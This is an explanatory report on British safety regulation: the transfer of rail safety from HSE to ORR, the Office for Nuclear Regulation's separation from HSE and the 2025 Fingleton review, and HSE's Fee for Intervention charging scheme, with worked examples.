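The branch cannot give orders. It sends its recommendations mainly to ORR, which must see that companies consider them and report back on the result. The branch can also criticise ORR. It is part of the transport department, which is less than ideal now that the department pays for so much of the railway, but the branch's chief inspector decides how to investigate and what to publish.

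A drawback of the separation is that the police, the regulator and the branch may all need the same wreckage and witnesses. After the Croydon tram crash of November 2016, in which seven people died, the branch reported on the causes within about a year. ORR built a criminal case, and in 2023 a court fined Transport for London £10 million and the tram operator £4 million. If one body had done both jobs, the public might have waited until 2023 for a full explanation, or the trial might have had to deal with a report that already assigned fault.

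### The case for putting safety beside money

In October 2000 a broken rail at Hatfield derailed an express and killed four people. Railtrack imposed speed restrictions across the network, its costs rose sharply, and the government put it into administration a year later. By January 2004, when the transport secretary Alistair Darling announced a review of the industry, the government was as worried about the cost of the railways as about the risk of crashes.

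The white paper *The Future of Rail* followed on 15 July. According to CMS's summary of its main themes, the government would decide how much public money the railway received and what it wanted in return, while ORR would make sure the price was right and take over safety from HSE. Darling told Bill Callaghan, chair of the Health and Safety Commission, that the move was meant to simplify regulation and "does not stem from criticism of HSE". He saw advantages in giving safety to a body with a wider remit across the industry, according to the letters in Wired-GOV's *The Department for Transport's (DfT) Rail Review* (2004).

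An invented example shows the possible advantage. An HSE inspector requires Network Rail to replace a level crossing with a £5 million bridge, but ORR has already fixed Network Rail's income for five years and allowed nothing for the bridge. Network Rail has to take the money from something else, perhaps track renewal, which could matter more for safety. If the inspector and the people who set the income work for the same organisation, they can agree on priorities before they fix the income.

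The trade magazine Railway Gazette wrote that the inspectorate had lost expertise and much of its respect since 1990, and that a rush to prosecute after every accident had created a climate of fear and raised costs. This is hard to reconcile with Cullen's finding that the inspectors had trusted companies too much. Both could be true if HSE became stricter after Ladbroke Grove, but in that case the prosecutions were partly a response to its earlier leniency.

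Opponents could cite Cullen, who had recommended that HSE keep the job. *Goodbye SRA*, by the passenger campaign group Railfuture, reported the objection that a safety regulator should be visibly independent of both the industry and the economic regulator, particularly with so much public money involved. In *Railways may be better run, but will they run on time?*, the Independent thought HSE might have become over-cautious but feared that the merger would "produce a swing too far the other way". Callaghan wrote that some in the industry seemed to want a more relaxed regime, and that the industry had often resisted ordinary good practice from elsewhere. He asked Darling for adequate funding for inspectors and for a governing structure that kept ORR's safety work independent of its other functions.

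Darling replied that the 1974 Act would still apply, that he would strengthen ORR's board before the transfer, and that funding would be a matter for that board. His answer on funding was the weakest because he gave no minimum.

ORR also had a conflict of interest similar to the Department of Energy's offshore before 1991, because the Railways Act 1993 gave the rail regulator a duty to promote the use and development of the railways. Unlike the department, ORR was independent of ministers, but it had an incentive to keep costs down. The law already weighs cost against safety, and a company that fails to take a reasonably practicable measure cannot defend itself by saying that ORR left the measure out of its budget. The greater risk was that inspectors would stop asking for expensive measures, and no written assurance could rule that out.

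### The same powers under another regulator

The transfer to ORR took place on 1 April 2006 under the Railways Act 2005. The inspectors' powers did not need rewriting, because section 18 of the 1974 Act lets ministers make another body responsible for enforcing the Act in a particular field. Councils already enforced it in shops and offices on that basis. ORR appoints its own inspectors, who have the same powers under the Act as HSE's, and firms appeal against their notices to the same tribunals. ORR renamed the inspectorate its Safety Directorate in 2009, but still has a chief inspector of railways.

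Unlike HSE, ORR is a non-ministerial department, the status that Gill Weeks thought HSE might eventually need, and it funds its safety work through a levy on railway companies. Those companies now need a safety certificate or authorisation instead of an accepted safety case, so permissioning continues in a different form.

ORR's inspectors have used their powers against Network Rail, whose income ORR sets. In July 2019, the month a train killed two track workers at Margam in Wales, ORR served two improvement notices on the company over the protection of people working on the line. Network Rail had long relied on lookouts to warn gangs of approaching trains, and it largely ended that practice over the next few years. ORR required this change even though it was expensive, which is better evidence against the critics' fear than Darling's assurances.

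ORR's record on the Underground is harder to interpret. Thirty years after the King's Cross fire, an ORR inspector reported two prosecutions and seven enforcement notices against London Underground in seven years, and called such enforcement "thankfully rare". Three of the team worked only on the Underground, following a five-year plan to examine how the company managed its main risks. Enforcement may have been rare because the company was well run, or because its inspectors had grown comfortable with it, a criticism Cullen had made of their predecessors.

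### Whether the railway became safer

The table lists the main-line train accidents since 1997 that killed people on board, up to the end of 2024.

| Accident | Safety regulator | Deaths on board | What started it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southall, 1997 | HSE | 7 | train passed a red signal |
| Ladbroke Grove, 1999 | HSE | 31 | train passed a red signal |
| Hatfield, 2000 | HSE | 4 | broken rail |
| Great Heck, 2001 | HSE | 10 | car ran off a motorway onto the line |
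| Potters Bar, 2002 | HSE | 6 | faulty points |
| Ufton Nervet, 2004 | HSE | 6 | car on a level crossing |
| Grayrigg, 2007 | ORR | 1 | faulty points |
| Stonehaven, 2020 | ORR | 3 | debris washed onto the track |
| Talerddig, 2024 | ORR | 1 | two trains collided |

Sixty-four people died in the first six accidents and five in the last three, although the railway was carrying far more passengers by then. Passenger journeys passed a billion a year shortly before the 2004 review (Hansard (2004)) and reached about 1.75 billion before the pandemic. The table excludes trams, so ORR's column omits the seven deaths in the Croydon crash.

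The fall is real, but ORR can claim little credit for it. The system for stopping trains at red signals was in place by the end of 2003, and by the end of 2005 operators had scrapped nearly all their old slam-door carriages, which crumpled badly in a crash. Network Rail was replacing worn track after Hatfield. HSE said in 2004 that the main indicators had improved steadily since 1990, so the trend began before the transfer. Two of the six earlier accidents started with a car, and no railway inspector could have done much to prevent those.

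ORR also reports that the industry "closed or addressed" all 200 recommendations from the inquiries into Southall and Ladbroke Grove, including 28 on train protection (ORR). ORR was responsible for overseeing this work, so its account is not independent, and a recommendation can be "closed" because a company gave a good reason for doing something else.

The evidence is enough to reject the prediction that safety would suffer once the safety regulator also controlled costs. It does not show that HSE would have done worse. Much of the improvement came from equipment that HSE had already made companies fit, and the 1974 Act gave inspectors the same powers under either regulator.

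## Nuclear regulation, from an inspectorate inside HSE to an independent body

The nuclear inspectors moved from HSE to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on 1 April 2014, eight years after the railway inspectors left. The government thought HSE could not hire enough nuclear inspectors as part of the civil service; the move was not a response to a disaster. ONR has more than 600 staff, and critics now mainly complain that it is slow and too cautious.

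### From Windscale to HSE

In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for nuclear weapons caught fire at Windscale in Cumberland and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. The government destroyed milk from some 200 square miles. The Atomic Energy Authority ran the reactor, and no outside inspector judged its safety. Parliament responded with the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959, which required a licence for commercial reactors and led to the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. The Act exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, so at first the new inspectors had no power over Windscale.

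The inspectorate joined HSE in 1975, and its work influenced how HSE regulated every other industry. In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power people should have to tolerate. HSE set these out in a 1992 document and extended them to all industries in 2001. The guidelines divide risks into those unacceptable whatever the benefit, those tolerable if the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable, and those so small that inspectors need not press for further reductions.

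### How a site licence works

Nobody may operate a nuclear reactor in Great Britain without a site licence, which ONR now grants under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Only a corporate body can hold one, according to ONR's *Legal framework and regulations*. Before granting a licence, ONR considers the site, the applicant's technical and organisational ability, and its plans for meeting the licence conditions. A new operator needs a new licence even if the plant stays the same. In March 2026 ONR granted a licence to Nuclear Restoration Services for Hunterston B, a closed power station in Ayrshire, two weeks before the company took over the site and 246 staff from EDF (Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, *Two weeks to go*, 2026).

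Every licence has the same 36 standard conditions. Most are goal-setting and require the operator to make and carry out "adequate arrangements" for a subject such as training, maintenance or emergencies. The operator writes these arrangements and breaches the licence if it then ignores them.

Some conditions allow ONR to set hold points, where work must stop until ONR consents to the next stage. A company building a reactor divides the job into stages, and ONR can forbid it, for example, to load the first fuel without consent. The same applies to major modifications and decommissioning. Working reactors must also shut down periodically for inspection and maintenance, and cannot restart until ONR agrees. Around 2011 one operator had about five such shutdowns a year, lasting 55 days on average.

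Another condition lets ONR order an operator to shut down any plant or process on the site. ONR's inspectors can also serve improvement and prohibition notices, as HSE's can. But the hold points matter more from day to day, because ONR can keep a reactor shut by withholding consent until the operator has made its case, without having to prove that anything is dangerous. This is a strong protection for the public, but a reactor can also stand idle because no specialist is free to read the paperwork.

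### How assessors judge a radiation dose

ONR's inspectors judge an operator's safety case against the Safety Assessment Principles, which include nine numerical targets. Each target has an upper figure, the basic safety level, and a lower one, the basic safety objective. If a site exceeds the level, ONR will consider shutting it down or restricting its work. Once a site meets the objective, inspectors spend no more time on the matter, but the operator must still make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable.

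For people living near a site, the level is 1 millisievert (mSv) of radiation a year, which is also the legal limit, and the objective is 0.02 mSv. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv.

The objective comes from the risk of death that HSE treats as broadly acceptable for a member of the public, which is one in a million each year. The standard model of radiation risk assumes that harm rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose, with a 5% chance of fatal cancer for each sievert (1,000 mSv). Dividing 0.000001 by 0.05 gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv, a year.

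Suppose an operator claims that its discharges give the most exposed neighbour a dose of 0.05 mSv a year. The assessor would first ask how the operator reached that figure, which depends on measurements of what leaves the site, a model of how it spreads through air and water, and assumptions about how the neighbour lives. If the operator assumed an average diet but some local families eat shellfish every day, the true dose could be several times higher.

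If the assessor accepts 0.05 mSv, the dose is well below the legal limit but above the objective, so the operator has to show that it could not reasonably do more to reduce it. The assessor will compare the site with relevant good practice, the precautions that the regulator recognises as the right standard for similar work. If every similar station has a filter on its discharge pipe, the assessor will expect one here, and the operator will struggle to argue that it costs too much.

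If the filter is a new type that nobody else uses, the operator can compare its cost with its benefit. For example, a £2 million filter might halve the dose to 400 neighbours who each receive the full 0.05 mSv. That would prevent 400 × 0.000025 × 0.05 = 0.0005 deaths a year, or 0.02 over 40 years. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the filter is worth £40,000. It costs 50 times that, so the operator could lawfully refuse to fit it, even though the dose would stay above the objective. The result is rough, because the risk from such small doses is uncertain and the international commission that sets radiation standards warns against adding them up to predict deaths.

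The operator might still buy the filter to avoid a delay. One nuclear company told the government that a delay in restarting a single reactor could cost it between £0.5 million and £1.25 million a day. On those figures, a four-day delay while the operator argued with ONR would cost at least as much as the filter.

### Too few specialists

Between the 1980s and the early 2000s, international interest in nuclear power declined, universities trained fewer nuclear engineers, and the average age of inspectors rose. A new recruit needed four years to become a competent inspector. In January 2008 the government announced that it wanted new nuclear power stations. Companies planned up to 16 gigawatts of capacity, with the first reactor due in 2018. Each design needed assessing, and the old reactors needed more attention as they aged.

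The shortage of inspectors was already causing delays, according to the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) impact assessment *Creation of the Statutory Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)* (2011). One reactor stood idle for over a year while its operator revised the safety case for its graphite core. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owned the reactor, attributed about two months of this to the shortage, at a cost of some £10 million a month. Half of another plant, which made highly hazardous material safe, was shut for about three months, and the company running it said it had been ready to restart many weeks before it got permission. The authority did not blame the regulator outright, since the company's safety case may have been at fault. But the example shows that slow regulation can make a site more dangerous as well as more expensive.

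HSE could not simply offer higher salaries, because its inspectors were civil servants. Recruitment needed approval from several parts of government, at a time when the civil service was not growing. Even so, the government approved a significant pay rise for nuclear inspectors in 2007 and another in 2008/09. HSE also opened offices in London and Cheltenham to attract candidates, and the number of recruits rose substantially. DECC concluded that only new legislation could solve the problem in the long term. The evidence suggests that the civil service could pay more when ministers wanted it to, but each exception took a special effort.

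In December 2008 the government published a review of nuclear regulation by Tim Stone for the energy secretary. Stone recommended giving the nuclear regulator its own governing body and enough financial and organisational freedom to meet its needs. He also suggested considering whether it should take over the transport department's work on moving radioactive materials.

By then the inspectorate was becoming a broader nuclear regulator. In 2007 HSE had taken over the civil nuclear security office, which protects sites and materials from theft and sabotage, and the safeguards office, which helps show that civil nuclear material does not end up in weapons. Legally, many of these functions still belonged to the energy secretary, who delegated them to HSE. DECC thought this made it hard for the public and the industry to see who was responsible for what.

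### The options and their estimated value

In 2009 the government consulted on making the nuclear regulator a separate statutory body. It rejected a non-profit company because people might think a commercial enterprise was regulating nuclear safety. It also rejected an agency inside HSE with its own board, because HSE would still have to weigh nuclear work against its other priorities and the agency could not control its own finances and hiring.

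Ministers drafted an order to create the new body in March 2010, but there was no time to put it to Parliament before the general election. In February 2011 the employment minister, Chris Grayling, promised a new law. In the meantime, the government set up ONR as an agency of HSE, the option it had earlier rejected, on 1 April 2011.

DECC's impact assessment, dated October that year, compared keeping the agency with creating a public corporation. These are its central estimates for 2011 to 2020.

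| Cost or benefit of a public corporation | £ million |
|---|---|
| Setting it up | −0.9 |
| Extra running costs, mainly salaries | −55.8 |
| Existing reactors restart two days a year sooner | +21.5 |
| The first new reactor opens a month sooner | +60.9 |
| Net benefit | +25.7 |

DECC based the benefits of avoiding delays to a new reactor on the cost of generating the same electricity at other power stations. A new reactor of 1,600 megawatts, running at 90% of capacity, produces about 1.07 million megawatt-hours in a month. Replacing that with gas or coal would cost £77.7 million, or £60.9 million after discounting for the wait until 2018. DECC estimated a net result between a loss of £21.3 million and a gain of £100.1 million, depending on the length of the delays avoided.

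The largest benefit did not occur in the period DECC studied. No new reactor opened in 2018, and Hinkley Point C, the first of the new stations, was still under construction in 2026. Without that benefit, DECC's central estimate becomes a loss of £35.2 million. The reform may still prove worthwhile, since ONR may save time on later reactors, and some of the extra salaries in the estimate were for inspectors to work on the new stations. But the claim that a separate regulator would quickly pay for itself depended on a building programme that the regulator did not control.

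Leaving HSE also put ONR outside the Crown, so it could no longer reclaim some of its VAT. DECC expected this to add £4–5 million a year to the industry's bills. ONR would save about £1.3 million a year by no longer paying for HSE's offices and support services, but DECC assumed that HSE would have to bear those costs instead.

### What changed in 2014 and what did not

The Energy Act 2013 made ONR responsible for nuclear safety, security and safeguards, the transport of radioactive materials, and ordinary health and safety on nuclear sites. On 1 April 2014 it became a public corporation, a publicly owned body with its own legal identity. Its staff left the civil service, and it could set their pay and conditions within wider government guidelines. It also gained its own accounts and control of its budget, though ministers still approve its annual plan. The chief nuclear inspector became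 a statutory post. According to ONR's first chair, Nick Baldwin, in *ONR's new role comes at crucial time for UK industry*, ONR soon used its new freedom to sponsor undergraduates.

The safety rules for operators stayed the same, and so did nearly all of the inspectors' powers. Parliament extended those powers to a few security, safeguards and transport functions. ONR still got most of its money from the companies it regulates. HSE charges most firms for an inspection only if it finds a breach, but nuclear operators pay for their regulator's work whether or not they have done anything wrong. DECC expected these charges to bring in £62.5 million of ONR's £65.9 million budget for 2013/14, or about 95%, and the share was about the same in 2025.

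ONR had 421 staff in August 2011, shortly before 16 people joined from the transport department, and more than 600 by 2025. Both figures include support staff, so the number of inspectors ONR gained is unclear. Some of the growth reflects extra work, but an increase of about 40% suggests that the new freedoms helped, especially as HSE had struggled to fill its nuclear vacancies.

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) found that both regulators and operators still lacked enough experienced specialists for the projects the government planned. A regulator that pays more can hire more of the available engineers, but it may take them from the operators, who then pay for their former staff through ONR's fees. Training more engineers would help both regulators and operators but takes years.

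Relying on fees also makes it harder for ONR to prepare for a new type of reactor before a company proposes one, because it can only recover the cost of research and staff training related to technology it already regulates. HSE's laboratory at Buxton had a similar difficulty when it depended on paying customers.

### The complaint that ONR is too cautious

In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a taskforce to review nuclear regulation, and later appointed John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to lead it. In its final report in November, the taskforce called for a "radical reset" and made 47 recommendations. Fingleton praised the industry's safety record and said regulation was not the only reason for high costs, but argued that it had helped make Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects.

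The dose targets were one of his main examples. He pointed out that the objective of 0.02 mSv for the public is less than a hundredth of what the average person receives, and far below the 0.3 mSv that international experts recommend as a planning limit for a single site. He also said that ONR's predecessor had lowered the targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen. If regulators tighten a target whenever the industry does better than it requires, careful operators make the rules stricter for everyone, whether or not the extra safety is worth the cost.

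In ONR's defence, inspectors use the objective to decide when to stop asking questions, not as a limit. The operator in the filter example could stay above it by showing that the improvement cost far too much. Fingleton argues more persuasively that operators rarely make that argument because they fear delay and damage to their relationship with the regulator, and many have few competitors and little financial reason to keep costs down. One told the taskforce that it had not used factory-built modules, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like them. The regulator said that nobody had asked. In that case, changing how strict ONR was would have made no difference unless the company had been willing to talk to it.

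Another example is Winfrith, a former reactor site in Dorset, where a specialist contractor spent four years removing asbestos under a plan worked out with ONR and HSE's asbestos experts. A change of regulators then led to the withdrawal of the plan, and the site operator had to get its own asbestos licence even though the contractor already had one. This delayed the project by 12 months and cost about £8.5 million, but did not change how the work was done. Fingleton does not explain which regulator made the decision. Even so, the Robens committee had hoped to end this kind of problem by putting the inspectorates into one body, and separating ONR from HSE created a new boundary where it could happen.

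To let people speak openly, Fingleton's taskforce did not publish references for its case studies, so outsiders cannot easily check them. It also took the government's commitment to nuclear power as its starting point. Operators and developers had an interest in lighter regulation, and nobody can say how much of the good safety record is due to the caution they complained about.

His findings also cast doubt on DECC's reasoning in 2011, when it blamed delays mainly on a shortage of specialists and expected a better-staffed regulator to be faster. By 2025 ONR had many more staff, but Fingleton thought safety cases had become so long and complicated that both regulators and operators had to pay consultants to handle them. Having more staff can speed up the review of these documents, but it does not necessarily lead the regulator to ask for shorter ones.

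### A commission above the regulators

Fingleton's most ambitious proposal is a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, whose five full-time members would make the final decisions on major questions of safety, security, planning and the environment. A new power station now needs approval from several bodies, any one of which can delay it. The commission would settle disputes between regulators and could direct them on how to handle an application if the developer asked. ONR would still inspect existing sites and enforce the law there.

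The chief nuclear inspector would chair the commission while also running ONR, which makes the commission a questionable body to review ONR's decisions. Fingleton proposed that a deputy chief inspector should take over when there was a conflict, but the deputy would be judging their own superior's work. The prime minister would appoint the independent members. Fingleton insisted that ministers should not interfere in ONR's safety decisions. The commission's ability to protect that independence would depend on how the law limited its power to give directions.

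Until Parliament creates the commission, Fingleton wanted one regulator, usually ONR, to lead on each major project. His model was a group of six organisations at Sellafield, including ONR, the Environment Agency and the energy department, whose leaders have met every three months since 2014 to remove obstacles to cleaning up the site. Similar groups elsewhere have been less successful, and he suggested this was because they had no equally urgent shared problem.

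He also recommended merging the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator into ONR. The defence regulator is part of the Ministry of Defence and, unlike ONR, has no legal powers of its own. It can take its concerns to senior officials and make recommendations, but cannot enforce them. Some sites answer to both regulators, sometimes for the same equipment.

Other recommendations would change how ONR judges risk. The government would decide what level of risk is tolerable, and a staff member from outside each project team would challenge decisions that seemed too cautious. Elected ministers can reasonably decide how much the country should spend to avoid a small risk, but they also want the power stations built, so they will be tempted to set the tolerable level with a particular project in mind.

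### What has happened since the review

The government published its plan in March 2026 and accepted all 47 recommendations. It expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, asked the regulators to explain within six months how they would change.

ONR replied in September, and World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) summarises its letter. ONR had set up a group to coordinate the regulators, issued new guidance on writing clearer and more proportionate safety cases, and adopted a more flexible approach to assessing reactor designs. ONR also supported the commission and a change to how it charges. The Environment Agency supported the reforms too, but warned that finding enough nuclear experts would be critical.

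ONR is also revising the Safety Assessment Principles. It consulted on them from July to September and expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). A separate policy explains that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept, not a legal requirement, and should inform an inspector's judgement. This addresses Fingleton's complaint that inspectors and operators had come to treat good practice as fixed rules. The policy's success will depend on whether operators feel safe proposing alternatives.

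ONR can make these changes itself, but the commission needs an Act of Parliament. In June 2026 the energy minister Michael Shanks said the government would introduce a Nuclear Regulation Bill "when Parliamentary time allows" (Shanks (2026), *Nuclear Power*). In September the merger with the defence regulator was still only a commitment. That month the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, and some decisions on the definition of risk were more than 90 days late (reported in Wangmo (2026), *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). In late November the overhaul was still unfinished, and the government was aiming to cut the time it takes to assess a reactor design to two years (Bradstock (2026), *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*).

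### A sponsor that promotes nuclear power

On 1 August 2026 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero replaced the Department for Work and Pensions as ONR's sponsor. Work and Pensions had the role only because it sponsored HSE, and ONR had come from HSE. Many people told Fingleton that this arrangement weakened ONR's accountability, because Work and Pensions had no policy on nuclear power and little interest in it. Others worried that a regulator reporting to a ministry that promotes nuclear technology would be less independent. Fingleton saw no clear solution and made no recommendation.

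The same worry arose over offshore safety before Piper Alpha. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international treaty that Britain has signed, requires countries to keep their nuclear regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. When the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The government then created a new regulator under the environment ministry. In Britain, the chief nuclear inspector's report on Fukushima recommended that the new ONR be able to show its independence from promoters of nuclear energy, and ministers cited this in support of the 2013 Act.

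ONR has replied that it "retains sole statutory authority for regulatory decisions". Its legal basis and powers have not changed, and its inspectors do not work for the energy department, unlike the offshore inspectors, who once did. The energy department also had powers over ONR before the move, and has to report to Parliament every year on how it used them (Shanks (2025)). Because operators pay fees, the department provides only a small part of ONR's budget and could not easily leave ONR short of money.

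ONR's reply is accurate, but the department can influence the regulator without making its decisions. It now handles ONR's board appointments and government grant. It is also responsible for the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, whose subsidiaries run Sellafield and other sites that ONR inspects. The government plans to give ONR a legal duty, secondary to safety, to support growth, energy and national security through the nuclear industry (from Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*). A minister who wanted quicker approvals could then appoint a chair who gave that duty more weight, without interfering in individual cases.

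The energy department is better placed than Work and Pensions to notice when ONR lacks staff or the law is out of date. Parliament could keep that advantage without the conflict of interest by giving a select committee a say in appointing ONR's chair and chief inspector. It could do this in the promised bill.

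## Charging firms that break the law through Fee for Intervention

HSE charges companies for its work in two ways. Operators of the most hazardous sites, such as oil platforms and large chemical works, pay for the hours inspectors spend on them, whether or not anything is wrong. Nuclear operators pay ONR on the same principle. Most other firms pay only if an inspector finds that they have broken the law and tells them so in writing. HSE calls this second charge Fee for Intervention (FFI). It began on 1 October 2012 and brought in £17.2 million in 2024/25, about 5.5% of HSE's spending that year.

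### What major-hazard operators pay

The main onshore charging scheme comes from the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH), which cover sites holding large quantities of dangerous substances. In November 2025 inspectors visited a fertiliser company in Montrose that kept ammonium nitrate, which has explosive properties, at four locations. According to board papers from HSE (2026), the company agreed that the four formed a single site and notified HSE that its stock exceeded the COMAH threshold. HSE can now bill the company by the hour for routine regulation.

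Each scheme has its own hourly rate. When HSE's board approved the 2026/27 rates in January 2026, members asked why the rates differed. One reason given was that a rate can include "common good" work, such as meetings with industry, as well as time spent on a particular site. The minister, Sir Stephen Timms, then approved the increases, which HSE (2026) announced in April.

| Scheme | Hourly rate to March 2026 | Hourly rate from April 2026 |
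|---|---|---|
| Offshore | £322 | £332 |
| COMAH | £212 | £218 |
| FFI | £183 | £188 |

HSE aims only to cover its costs. In 2024/25 offshore fees came to £17.9 million, slightly more than the work cost. COMAH fees came to £8.9 million, which was £1.2 million less than the work cost. HSE blamed the shortfall mainly on staff turnover, as trainees had replaced experienced inspectors. Because HSE charges by the hour, it has fewer hours to bill while trainees learn, but it still has to pay them.

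Operators can query or dispute these invoices, but they pay for inspections whatever the inspector finds. Under FFI, HSE bills a firm only if the inspector decides it has broken the law, and most of the controversy about the scheme comes from that.

### From an inspector's opinion to an invoice

The current rules, the Health and Safety and Nuclear (Fees) Regulations 2022, set two conditions for a fee, according to HSE's *What is fee for intervention?*. The firm must be breaking safety law or have broken it, and an inspector must hold that opinion and notify the firm in writing. A firm that was obeying the law therefore owes no fee, even if the inspector thought otherwise, and firms can dispute the breach as well as the size of the bill.

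HSE defines a "material breach" as a breach of health and safety law that an inspector considers serious enough to need a formal letter. This definition is close to circular, though inspectors are supposed to judge seriousness with the Enforcement Management Model. In the letter, called a notification of contravention, the inspector must name the law, give reasons for the decision and tell the firm that a fee is payable. HSE does not charge for advice, including written advice.

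A case from September 2025 shows how a firm can owe a fee without receiving an improvement or prohibition notice. A logistics company was handling used engine parts for a car manufacturer, and the parts could expose workers to hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer. The manufacturer had put a warning on its online supplier portal, but nobody had directed the company to it. A manufacturer's representative raised the danger on a visit in February 2024, but the work continued until July 2025. After a worker complained to HSE, an inspector found both firms in material breach and wrote to each.

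Once an inspector has sent such a letter, HSE has to charge the firm, even if it cooperates. HSE's *Guidance on the application of Fee for Intervention (FFI)* (2022) describes recovering the cost as a duty, so the inspector cannot waive the fee. The inspector's discretion comes earlier, when deciding whether to send a letter or give advice.

The fee covers the whole original visit, including time spent on things that were in order. It also covers writing reports, getting specialist advice, interviewing workers, and helping the firm fix the breach. If several firms share the blame, HSE divides the time between them. In England and Wales the charge stops when a prosecution begins in court, and in Scotland when HSE sends its report to the prosecutor. If the prosecution fails, HSE repays the part of the fee that relates only to that offence, according to Solicitors Journal's *Health & safety*.

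The firm has 30 days to pay the invoice. It can first query the invoice with HSE's FFI team. If it is not satisfied with the answer, it has 21 days to lodge a formal dispute, which now goes to an independent panel.

### A bill for £1,880

In this invented example, an inspector visits a joinery workshop with 12 employees and finds a saw without a guard and a dust extractor that nobody has serviced. The rest of the workshop is in good order. The inspector sends a notification of contravention and serves an improvement notice.

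| Work | Hours | Charge at £188 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to the workshop | 4 | £752 |
| Writing the notification and the notice | 3 | £564 |
| Advice from an HSE ventilation specialist | 1.5 | £282 |
| Calls to the firm and checking the repairs | 1.5 | £282 |
| Total | 10 | £1,880 |

At the launch rate of £124 an hour, the same work would have cost £1,240. If the inspector had thought the faults minor and given only advice, the firm would have paid nothing. An 80-hour accident investigation would cost the firm £15,040 before the case reached court.

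The example is fairly typical. Before the scheme began, HSE estimated that an inspection ending in a notice would cost about £1,400 on average, or about 11 hours at £124 an hour.

### Why ministers charged only the firms at fault

The government announced the policy in March 2011, a few months after telling HSE to save at least 35% over four years. Ministers considered charging every firm that HSE inspected, but decided this would be unfair to low-risk employers who obeyed the law. They refused to exempt very small businesses, whose workers need the same protection as anyone else's, but did exempt self-employed people who put only themselves at risk.

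Councils asked to stay out of the scheme. Most thought it would be more trouble than it was worth and would disrupt their other dealings with local businesses. As a result, HSE bills a factory for an unguarded saw, but a shop with the same saw gets no bill because the council enforces the law there.

HSE estimated that workplace injuries and illness cost Britain £14 billion in 2009/10, and that employers bore only £3.1 billion of it. Most of the rest fell on workers and their families. This is a good reason to make careless employers pay more, but FFI recovers only the cost of the inspector's time, a tiny part of the total.

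The fee is also a weak deterrent on its own. If the joinery workshop expects an inspector once in 20 years, a bill of £1,880 works out at £94 a year, which will not persuade it to buy a £3,000 guard. HSE accepted that the average cost to a firm would be low but argued, on the evidence of a handful of interviews, that people dislike losses enough to change their behaviour anyway.

Fairness is a stronger argument for the scheme. In late 2011, 87 inspectors tested it in two regions, calculating fees without sending bills. One employer told HSE that it was welcome to charge a rival who did shoddy work and undercut him on price. Before the scheme, that employer's taxes had helped pay for the rival's inspections.

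### Less than half the forecast income

HSE forecast that charging lawbreaking firms, together with a new charge on operators of onshore boreholes, would raise £37 million in 2013/14 and £39 million a year from then on, but actual income was always well below these forecasts.

| Year | FFI income |
|---|---|
| 2013/14 | £8.7 million |
| 2014/15 | about £12 million |
| 2015/16 | about £15 million |
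| 2023/24 | £15.4 million |
| 2024/25 | £17.2 million |

The first figure is from HSE's accounts for that year, and the next two are from the law firm Pinsent Masons, as reported by Construction Management. The scheme launched six months late, which may explain some of the early shortfall but not the later one.

Because the hourly rate has risen, the hours charged have fallen further short of HSE's expectations than the income has. At £124 an hour, the expected £39 million would have paid for about 315,000 hours. The rate was £163 in 2022, according to the law firm Ashfords, and £183 by 2025/26, so the income for 2024/25 represents roughly 100,000 hours, or a third of what HSE had expected.

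The shortfall is some evidence against the accusation that inspectors went looking for money. If they had been under heavy pressure to meet the forecast, income should have been closer to it after twelve years. But income could also have fallen short for other reasons, such as too few inspectors, so the shortfall does not prove that the fee had no influence.

### Whether the fee changes behaviour

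HSE received 296 responses to its 2011 consultation. Supporters and opponents of charging shared many worries. They feared that HSE would choose its work to maximise receipts, that the fee would harm its relationship with employers, and that the definition of a material breach relied too heavily on the inspector's opinion. Some wanted only a formal notice to trigger the fee.

The incentive arises because a breach makes the whole visit chargeable. In the joinery example, the inspector has already spent four hours at the workshop. HSE earns £752 for those hours if the inspector sends a letter, and nothing if the inspector only gives advice. The inspector gets no commission, but HSE relies on the money. In its 2024/25 accounts, it listed income from cost recovery among the ways it planned to cover rising costs.

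Inspectors have little need to invent breaches. During a two-day campaign in Hull in November 2025, 19 of the 43 firms they visited were breaking the law. The risk is that they treat borderline faults as material, which would be hard to detect because either classification is defensible. An inspector who dislikes sending bills could also be tempted to call a serious fault minor.

FFI income doubled between 2013/14 and 2024/25, while the number of improvement and prohibition notices HSE served fell by more than half, from about 10,000. The extra income therefore did not come from serving more notices. The higher hourly rate explains part of the increase. Longer investigations might explain the rest, or inspectors might be sending more letters without notices, which HSE can still charge for and which firms cannot challenge at an employment tribunal.

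The effect on firms that want advice is even harder to measure. An employer who is unsure about a dust extractor can ring HSE for free advice, but inviting an inspector to look at it risks a bill for the whole visit. In HSE's 2024/25 survey, 91% of dutyholders said the outcome of their visit was proportionate to the risks. That is reassuring about those visits, but the survey could not count employers who decided not to ask for one.

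### Two verdicts in 2014

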